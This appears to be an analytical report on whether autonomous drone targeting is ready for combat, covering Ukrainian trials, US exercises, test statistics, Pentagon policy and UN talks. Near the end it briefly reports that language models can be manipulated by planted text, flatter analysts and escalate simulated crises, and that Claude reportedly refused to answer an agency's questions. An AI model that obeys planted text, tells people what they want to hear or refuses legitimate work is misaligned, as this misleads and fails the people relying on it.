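Emeneker had hoped that good results would help him find a buyer in the armed forces, so he had little reason to exaggerate the failures. But bad results also support his argument that the United States is far behind in drones. Two Ukrainian companies in the same project tested their drones in Ukraine, where the drones also fly in combat. One company had already met the contract's requirements, while a Russian attack had destroyed the other's factory.

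### From one hit in seven to three in four?

With terminal guidance, a pilot flies the drone until the target comes into view, marks it and lets the software steer from there. This addresses two problems with flying by hand. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before the drone arrives. The signal can also lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck at 40 km/h moves 22 to 33 metres.

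In March 2025, CSIS reported that autonomous navigation, a term it uses to include terminal guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The figures come from interviews rather than a controlled trial. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct, and some of those companies sell this kind of software.

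CSIS calls the gain three- to fourfold, but its own figures allow anything from 3.5-fold to eightfold, and the middle of each range gives

$$\frac{75\%}{15\%} = 5.$$

Success also depends on the pilot's skill. Operators told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeed in only 10 to 15% of missions, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. A rate of 70 to 80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times what those skilled pilots already achieve. If commanders give the guided drones to their best pilots, or save them for large vehicles in open ground, some of the apparent gain comes from the pilots and the targets rather than the guidance.

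It is also unclear which flights people had in mind. A drone has to get close enough to see its target before terminal guidance can help:

$$P(\text{hit}) = P(\text{target in view}) \times P(\text{hit} \mid \text{target in view}).$$

If half of all drones get the target in view and pilots then hit it 30% of the time, the overall success rate is 15%. If software raises the hit rate to 90%, the overall rate triples to 45%, which is still well short of 75%. At that hit rate, about 83% of drones would have to get the target in view to reach 75% overall. Some systems help more drones get that far, for instance by holding the drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed area. The interviewees may also have left out the drones that never got near a target.

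A strike can count as a success without destroying its target. Ukrainian forces expect a guided drone to hit within a "reasonable radius", which usually means somewhere on the tank or trench. A human pilot who aims for a tank's weakest point may do more damage even with a lower hit rate.

CSIS adds that units now need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine. These numbers roughly fit the success rates. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, a successful strike takes $1/p$ drones on average, or about 6.7 at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. But the estimates probably come from the same people, so their agreement is little extra evidence. It seems most likely that terminal guidance helps a lot and that nobody outside the Ukrainian armed forces knows exactly how much.

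### The Brave1 trial

In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the country's defence technology accelerator, ran a more formal test. RBC-Ukraine describes it as the first large trial of terminal guidance against moving ground targets in which every company faced the same scenario. The drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The target was a lightly armoured vehicle, according to Defense Daily.

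Each company had up to three attempts and passed if it hit the target at least twice. Six of the seven companies passed, and the organisers recommended their products for purchase.

This test is better evidence than the interviews because the organisers set the same task and pass mark for everyone. But it was short, and two hits in three attempts can't establish a hit rate. RBC-Ukraine mentions no jamming, decoys or other traffic in its description of the scenario. The drones had to follow a vehicle and steer into it, but didn't have to pick the right vehicle out of several. The organisers also aren't neutral, because Brave1's stated aim is to spread this technology as widely as possible among military units.

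When they announced the results, the ministry and Brave1 also said that the number of hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, but they gave no starting number. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, so a tenfold rise could still leave guided drones in the minority. If units flew ten times as many guided drones with the same success rate, hits would also rise tenfold. The announcement is therefore evidence that soldiers use the technology much more, which suggests they find it useful, but it doesn't show that the software has become more accurate.

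Ukraine also uses terminal guidance against targets in the air. Its interceptor drones increasingly steer themselves once an operator has locked on to a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. According to RBC-Ukraine, this helps them cope with bad weather, jamming and human error. This use of automation is also fairly safe, because a Shahed's shape and speed make it much easier to distinguish from civilian traffic than a military truck on a road.

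### Recognising a target from further away

CSIS reports that drones' target-recognition software once locked on from about 300 metres, but by early 2025 did so from 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. The extra distance lets a drone lock on before it comes within range of a vehicle's jammer.

But a long range doesn't make the software accurate, since it could still mistake a farm lorry for a military truck at 2 km. Ukraine's defence ministry has a better way to check accuracy. Its Avengers team, which analyses drone video, keeps a set of test images that developers can't train on. For a given Russian tank, the set includes images with unusual colours, camouflage, bushes or anti-drone nets. CSIS describes the test set but gives no scores.

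Zvook, a network of microphones that listens for drones and cruise missiles over about 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine, has a reported false positive rate of 1.6%. This could mean that 1.6% of alarms are false, which would be very good, or that 1.6% of harmless sounds cause an alarm. In the second case, 10,000 passing lorries and tractors would cause 160 false alarms, possibly more than the number of alarms caused by real threats. A false alarm does limited harm, because a common response is to switch on a radar and look. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the software.

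American soldiers have had less help from such software. In August 2025, the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) described target recognition on small drones as something researchers were still aiming to deliver. Soldiers were searching the video by eye. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reported that they were still doing so a year later, at a large exercise in California.

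### A drone that chose its own target

In January 2026, a small drone flew over a snowy test range in Sweden, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and bombed it. The drone belonged to ALMA, a programme of the weapons maker BAE Systems Bofors, and ran software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems.

According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people still set the limits of the mission on a map and pressed a button to start it. Within those limits, the software did everything from detection to attack. A pilot stood by with a working connection throughout but didn't have to step in.

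This is a clear public example of target selection by a learned system, but it is a single demonstration, and everything on the range had been put there for the test. An armoured vehicle on snow is also easy to see. The test can't show what the software would do with an ambulance, a decoy or a vehicle whose crew was trying to surrender. BAE's account of the three-day event that included the flight doesn't mention the strike, so the details come mainly from the software's developer.

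Evidence from wars is harder to interpret. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel said the drone could attack without a data link to its operator, but left unclear whether any of the drones had chosen its own target. Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI. Investigators can establish what a captured drone can do, but that doesn't tell them how its operators used it on a particular flight.

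Accounts of a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 differ over how much of the targeting was automated. Someone might have entered the station's coordinates, marked it on a video feed, or sent the drone to search the area for anything that resembled a target. The damage would be the same in all three cases. To distinguish them, investigators would need the drone's records or testimony from the people who launched it, who have reasons to exaggerate or deny what the software did.

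### Are autonomous weapons already in use?

Whether armies already use fully autonomous weapons depends partly on the definition. Such weapons are decades old under the definition given earlier, which the US Department of Defense also uses. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, flies over an area, detects radar transmitters whose positions nobody knew at launch, and attacks them.

The Harpy drone works because its task is narrow. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of an active radar. But the drone detects only the signal, so it cannot distinguish a radar in an empty field from one beside a block of flats. It also loses its target if the crew switches the radar off.

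CSIS uses a more demanding standard for autonomy, under which a system must be able to achieve its goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable surroundings. In March 2025, it concluded that autonomy by that standard was not yet present on the battlefield in Ukraine. Software helped with single steps, and people generally made the decisions to attack.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study and once advised the Ukrainian government, made a similar point at a webinar on uncrewed systems. According to Defense Daily, she said that technology for drones that need little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise. Her claim doesn't rule out that the technology has already been used, since an army can deploy an autonomous weapon that works badly.

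News reports sometimes suggest more autonomy than they describe. A headline in Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* translates as "Found it, hit it. No operator any more". But the speaker quoted beneath it praises AI for detecting a target a kilometre away, before the pilot can see it, and putting a square around it. This is target recognition, which can still leave the decision to a pilot.

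Secrecy around weapons makes it hard to establish how well autonomous systems have performed. A company may overstate its software's independence to attract buyers, while an army that has let software choose targets may prefer not to admit it. A government at war also has reason to describe enemy weapons as reckless. Public evidence indicates that narrow autonomous weapons such as the Harpy have existed for a long time. Drones that can choose among many kinds of target have worked at least once on a test range and may have worked in combat, but no public evidence shows that they work reliably there.

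### Heat, batteries and radio in the Mojave Desert

The US Army's largest recent test of autonomous combat equipment was Project Convergence-Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin, California, from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allied countries tested more than 90 technologies, weapons and ways of organising units, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A US regiment that specialises in playing the enemy was free to choose its own tactics against them, which made the exercise more demanding than a scripted demonstration.

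Much of the equipment worked poorly. iFeng's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal account, describes overheated servers and drained batteries that soldiers couldn't recharge. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in iced water over faulty antennas. Sgt. Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone, told DefenseScoop that "the longer you keep it around in the air, it's gonna overheat".

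Few of these problems had anything to do with AI.

| Problem | Immediate cause | Could better AI help? |
|---|---|---|
| The Bolt-M overheats while it searches for targets | Heat | Only by shortening the search |
| Batteries run down or won't charge | Heat | No |
| Drones lose contact behind ridges | Hills block the radio signal | Yes, if the drone could carry on alone |
| Video breaks up near enemy jammers | Jamming | Yes, for the same reason |
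| A gust could push a drone into a hillside | Wind | Perhaps, through better flight control |
| One drone takes 10 minutes to get into the air | Design or lack of practice | No |

The radio failures still matter for autonomy, because a drone that navigates by itself should be able to fly behind a hill and come back. Some of the drones could return on their own after losing their connection, but Interia's *Ćwiczenia USA. Test pokazał ograniczenia nowych technologii* reports that soldiers still had to control the flights and restore lost links. DefenseScoop describes scouts who risked revealing their position by carrying an antenna up a hill to regain contact with their drone.

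None of these reports describes software that attacked or recommended the wrong target. This is weak evidence that the software chooses targets well, because soldiers identified targets themselves on the video feed and decided which ones to strike. For the Bolt-M, the military required a person to take part in every decision that involved AI. Sky News Arabia (2026), which also retells the Journal's report, adds that soldiers flew the drones for short periods without making full use of their autonomous functions.

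Manufacturers and soldiers disagreed about basic facts. Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected to the Army's new command network, but every soldier DefenseScoop asked either said the drones were not connected or didn't know. A soldier who flew the Rogue 1, a drone by Teledyne FLIR, reported a 30-second delay, which the company called "suspect". The Army had kept company staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to manage alone. Teledyne's spokesman said this kept the company from immediately telling malfunctions from operator errors, and that there had been very little time to train the operators.

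Some of the equipment did well. A platoon that had lost all but one of its armoured vehicles used drones controlled by soldiers to score simulated kills on enemy vehicles without showing itself. A Shadow reconnaissance drone kept its connection when the enemy tried to jam it. Another drone, cooled by water, worked day and night.

On the last day, the Army announced that its command network was ready to expand to more units (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). The Army's evaluators were still working on the results when DefenseScoop published its report in August. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division took part, was more cautious. He called the network functional but not optimised, and said it had clearly improved since earlier tests.

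The desert failures resemble those of the X2, a drone made by the US company Skydio, in Ukraine in 2022. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies because the US military had set its requirements in the early 2010s for conditions in Iraq and Afghanistan, where jamming was rare. Russian jammers cut its connections and shortened its range. Skydio's staff then made more than 30 visits to Ukraine and built a new model that resists jamming. Radios and batteries, like neural networks, can fail outside the conditions they were built for, but their failures are easier to notice. When a drone overheats or loses its connection, its makers know they have something to fix.

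### Anduril's setbacks and its reply

Anduril acknowledged that the Bolt-M had overheated and told DefenseScoop that it was speeding up changes to the drone's cooling, software and operating procedures. Bennett had also wanted a better camera for judging targets. The company answered that good sensors are often heavy or expensive, and that the Bolt-M is a weapon its users expect to lose. A weaker camera is a sensible compromise when the drone is flying towards a target that somebody has already identified. It is harder to defend when soldiers use the drone mainly to look around, as Bennett did, because a poor picture makes it harder for people and software to recognise what they see.

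In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Anduril's software had stopped in the water during a US Navy exercise off California. The boats had rejected their commands and shut down as a precaution. The software failure was apparently in command handling, not target recognition. Like the Waymo taxis that stopped in the street during a power cut, the boats responded in a way that is safe in some places and dangerous in others, since other vessels could have run into them.

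The Journal also reported that Ukrainian forces had stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. In a 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, a drone from the same family, the ALTIUS-600, searched for possible targets until someone directed it towards one. Hürriyet Daily News mentions no faults with it. One good flight in an exercise doesn't outweigh a poor record in combat, but the drone may have improved in the intervening two years.

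Anduril told the Journal that failures are a normal part of developing weapons and that it tests its products hard to find them. This is a fair answer for the boats, because discovering a fault in an exercise does little harm, but a weaker one for the drones in Ukraine, which soldiers were already relying on.

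## Are autonomous combat systems ready, and how could that be shown?

Anyone who claims that a combat system is ready has to specify the task, the conditions, the failure rate its users will accept and what those users would do without it. Otherwise two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to use the system.

Suppose terminal guidance software hits a marked truck half the time. On a road near the front in Ukraine, that is good, because pilots who fly small, cheap drones by hand usually succeed in only 10 to 15% of missions, and a miss usually loses only the drone. If the truck is beside a hospital, the same software is a bad choice, because a miss might hit a ward and the commander could wait for the truck to leave.

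Software also shouldn't have to match people at their best if the real alternative is an operator who has watched video for twelve hours. But doing better than a jammed drone is too low a standard. A jammed drone rarely destroys its target, but it also rarely attacks the wrong object, such as a bus, so software could hit more targets and still do more harm. A test therefore has to count attacks on the wrong object separately from misses.

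### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}.$$

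| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support the 1% claim from 299 to 473. A good system can also fail such a test. One that fails on average once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299.

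The row that applies depends on how the army will use the system. Suppose it launches 1,000 drones that choose their own targets, and each passes 20 harmless vehicles. The drones then have 20,000 chances to attack a harmless vehicle. If the army will accept two such attacks on average, the failure rate can be at most 0.01%, and the testers need about 30,000 encounters without an error.

The trials also have to include the cases that matter often enough. If an ambulance appears in only 15 of 300 flights and the drone never attacks it, the testers can rule out only attack rates above 18%. Flights on the same day also have the same light and weather. If those conditions decide whether the software fails, 30 flights without a failure on each of ten days provide little more evidence than ten independent trials, which can rule out only failure rates above 26%.

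Showing that software is better than people takes even more trials. If operators pick the wrong vehicle in 2% of encounters and the software does so in 1%, testers need about 2,300 encounters with operators and another 2,300 with the software to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### What two hits in three can show

In the Brave1 trial of terminal guidance, a company passed if it hit a moving vehicle at least twice in up to three attempts. If its module hits with probability $p$ each time, it can pass with three hits or with two hits and a miss, which can come in three orders:

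$$P(\text{pass}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 84% |
| 90% | 97% |

A module that hits half the time therefore passes half the time. Six of the seven companies passed, which fits a true hit rate near 75%. But with only seven results, even if all the modules were equally good, any hit rate from about 45% to 97% would be consistent with the data. Weak modules can also pass by luck. If seven companies each entered a module that hits 30% of the time, the chance that at least one passed would be 82%.

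This is a reasonable way to screen a cheap weapon. The rule usually rejects modules that rarely work, and units can learn the rest by using the drones, since most failures are misses. If the organisers wanted 95% confidence in a hit rate above 75%, they could require 11 hits in a row. Neither rule would measure how often the software attacks the wrong vehicle, because the test apparently had only one vehicle to attack.

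### Evidence without 30,000 flights

Nobody will fly 30,000 live missions to test one version of a drone. Developers can instead run the software on recorded video, which is cheap and can include thousands of buses and ambulances. But the recordings show past conditions, and the people in them can't react to the drone.

An army can also let the software choose targets without giving it control of the weapon, then compare its choices with what the operators did. If 50 units each log 20 encounters a day, they collect 30,000 encounters in a month, in real weather and against a real enemy. The operators' decisions aren't always right, so someone has to investigate the disagreements. The comparison would miss errors that the software and the operators share.

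Written rules can limit the harm from errors that testing misses. A simple, verified program could keep the weapon locked outside a marked area or after a set time. Like the braking controller, it would need correct measurements, which an enemy can prevent by jamming or faking navigation signals.

### Why the evidence goes out of date

A test result applies to one version of the software. Retraining changes the whole network, so a new version may behave differently even if its ordinary test score stays the same. If a team retrains every week and wants 299 flights without a failure for each version, it has to fly 43 a day. Some updates affect fewer test results. A change to the radio code, for example, probably leaves the results for target recognition valid.

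A new enemy tactic can have the same effect without any change to the software. If the enemy fits a new kind of cage to a fifth of its vehicles and the software fails on all of those, a 1% failure rate in tests becomes about 21% in use. The old trials still cover vehicles without cages, but the enemy decides how many vehicles get them.

In a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth barred the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay, and officials will issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk.

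Skipping a second review makes sense for a system that hasn't changed, since an identical review would add little while drones are attacking soldiers. A retrained network is a harder case because it may look like the same product to a buyer. If officials don't count retraining as a material change, they could rely on evidence gathered before the network was retrained.

### What US policy requires

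The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commander can meet this requirement by assessing the area, deciding to launch the weapon there and judging that its use will be lawful. No person has to approve each attack.

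The 2023 directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. After a change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some defensive systems that a person supervises, such as those that protect a base from a sudden missile attack.

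These requirements are sensible and cover both updates and new enemy tactics. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so its effect depends on the officials and testers who apply it.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently oversees tests of major weapons, to be cut from 94 people to about 45. In autumn 2026 he began to reorganise the Pentagon's work on autonomous systems, aiming to create a separate military command for them. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. The people who will use a weapon often know best how to test it, but an organisation under pressure to deploy it quickly also has a reason to test it less strictly, which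 makes an independent office more important.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) suggests that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently" removed the human-judgment requirement, but the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement in April. In early June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That deadline passed in early September, apparently without public news of a new directive. By law, the Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change.

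US targeting doctrine, a separate document, did change. The version the Pentagon approved in April describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. It also warns that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The official was describing current practice, so the response doesn't contradict the doctrine's description of a possible future.

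### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known argument about readiness concerns language models. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later asked the companies to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its model Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that without better oversight, nobody could count on such weapons to show the judgment of professional soldiers. He didn't rule them out for the future. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it had not accepted.

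Amodei's statement gives no test results, so readers can't check from it how unreliable the models would be, and Anthropic had a contract and a reputation at stake. Other evidence supports his caution. Language models have made confident errors when researchers reworded problems, and they have escalated simulated crises. Paul Scharre adds in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that models can produce the answers analysts want to hear, and that an enemy could manipulate the models by planting text or false data.

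But Amodei's claim is about the largest general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The software that steers a drone in Ukraine is usually a small vision model that follows a vehicle in a camera image. It doesn't read documents, so it can't misread instructions in them, but it can lose track of a tank under a net. We can therefore infer little about one type of model from evidence about the other. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy.

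The Pentagon bases its case on speed and on who should decide. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he considers an automatic response low-risk because it would happen in space, against an attacking object. He also asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep.

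These tasks suit automation because the alternative may be no defence at all, but they are also unusually easy cases. In space there are no civilian vehicles to hit by mistake, although there are satellites. The laser would still have to tell hostile drones from friendly ones, and Patriot, another defensive system, made that kind of mistake in 2003. It is also unclear from SecurityWeek's account what a language model would do in either system.

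Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, but that he couldn't foresee every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. A supplier that can refuse a use in the middle of a war is a real problem for an army. "All lawful use" settles who decides, but the software may still be too unreliable for a lawful use. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

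On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court. The results so far conflict:

- In August, a federal court in California struck down one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found it to be "unlawful retaliation".
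- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the second law defines the risk more broadly and doesn't require a hostile supplier.

The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. Anthropic has challenged the second ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026).

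The appeals court also considered reliability. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the judges found this fear reasonable. The government's evidence included a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A test of readiness would have to measure both Anthropic's worry, that a model might attack when it shouldn't, and the Pentagon's, that it might stop when it shouldn't, because making a model more willing to abstain reduces the first error but increases the second.

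### What Ukrainian makers and humanitarian groups want

Russian jamming gives Ukrainian companies strong reasons to automate. Even so, Irina Terekh, who runs the weapons maker Fire Point, thinks a person should make the final decision. Her company's software compares the camera's view with a map to correct the last part of the route, according to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*. In some of Fire Point's systems a person makes the critical decision, and in others a person monitors the software and can step in.

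One expert whom UNN interviewed would keep the operator because a drone flying 200 km alone could make an error on the way and threaten civilians or its own side. Another says that software can head for the object that best matches a stored image, but can't yet decide, as an operator does, which vehicle is worth hunting. These are opinions rather than test results, but they are worth taking seriously because Ukraine would gain a lot from drones that need no operator, so its experts have little reason to understate what the technology can do.

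The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objects most strongly to autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It proposes banning them and allowing other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

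The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day. The bus is a lawful target during the trip, but it may be an ordinary bus again by the time a drone finds it, and it looks the same either way. A tank's shape is much better evidence of what it is. The proposed limit therefore reflects a real difference in how reliably software can recognise targets. It would also rule out many lawful targets, because armies move a lot of their supplies in ordinary trucks.

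Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons can't read subtle signs of what people intend, and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful attack. Better systems could weaken the first claim, and human soldiers misread people too. The second would remain even if the software made fewer mistakes than soldiers, because a court would still have to decide who was responsible for the remaining mistakes.

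### The UN conference of November 2026

Countries discuss such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines and bans blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

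The member countries left the instrument's legal force open. The expert group drafting it can recommend making it a binding protocol, according to Anews, but nobody has to accept that recommendation. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the members settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries objected to "negotiate". About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible.

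The conference set no standard for unpredictable weapons. The drafters will start from a text that the expert group adopted in September. According to the ICRC, a July draft of that text would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require. It also called for the weapon's choice of targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and for tests in realistic and varied conditions.

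The second requirement may have been dropped. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, writes that the expert group repeatedly considered the words "adequately predictable" but failed to agree on them (Legal Theory Blog, *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The prohibition seems to have lasted longer. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate lists the paragraph containing it among those that use "must", though he adds that the text creates no new legal obligations.

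Liivoja distinguishes technical from operational predictability, and the Harpy drone shows why both matter. Its makers can predict quite well that it will dive at an active radar, but the commander who launches it may not know which radar it will find or who lives nearby. More trials on a test range would improve technical predictability but do almost nothing for operational predictability, which a smaller search area or a shorter flight would improve more.

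"Adequately" also has to be defined by a number, or at least by a procedure for choosing one. A failure rate of 1% might be adequate for missiles in space but far too high for drones over a town. Liivoja recommends that any future agreement explain what predictability requires instead of just using the word. But armies may resist publishing exact conditions, because an enemy could learn from them where a weapon fails.

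### A judgment for each function

Navigation is ready for drones that have to fly through jamming, as long as a person plans the route and the loss of some drones is acceptable. Ukraine uses it in combat, where the alternative is often a drone that can't reach its target. The failures in Alaska show that each product needs its own trials. A drone that carries explosives over towns also needs a safe response for when it can't tell where it is, and testers should measure how often that response works.

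Terminal guidance is ready for use against military vehicles that a person has identified, in places where a miss is unlikely to hit anyone else. The hit rate is uncertain, but even the lowest rate consistent with the Brave1 results is well above the usual rate for small drones flown by hand. Terminal guidance is even more ready for use against Shahed attack drones, which are hard to mistake for civilian aircraft. It isn't ready for busy streets, because public tests haven't established how often the software switches from the marked vehicle to another one in traffic.

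Target recognition is ready to draw an operator's attention to part of an image, but not to be the only evidence for an attack, because most of its alarms could be false where targets are rare. Before relying on it, a unit should know what share of its alarms have been right in the unit's own area and in the current weather. Operators also need practice with the cases the software gets wrong, which Patriot's operators didn't have in 2003.

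Autonomous target selection is ready only for narrow tasks in which few harmless objects resemble the target, such as attacking active radars in a small area or defending a base or ship against incoming missiles under human supervision. For targeting vehicles on roads shared with civilians, the public evidence consists of a demonstration on a Swedish test range and disputed reports from wars, far short of 30,000 encounters without an error. Trials on recorded video, and trials of software that chooses targets but can't fire, could supply much of the missing evidence within months. The case for targeting people is weaker still, because testers would first have to agree on which attacks would be lawful.
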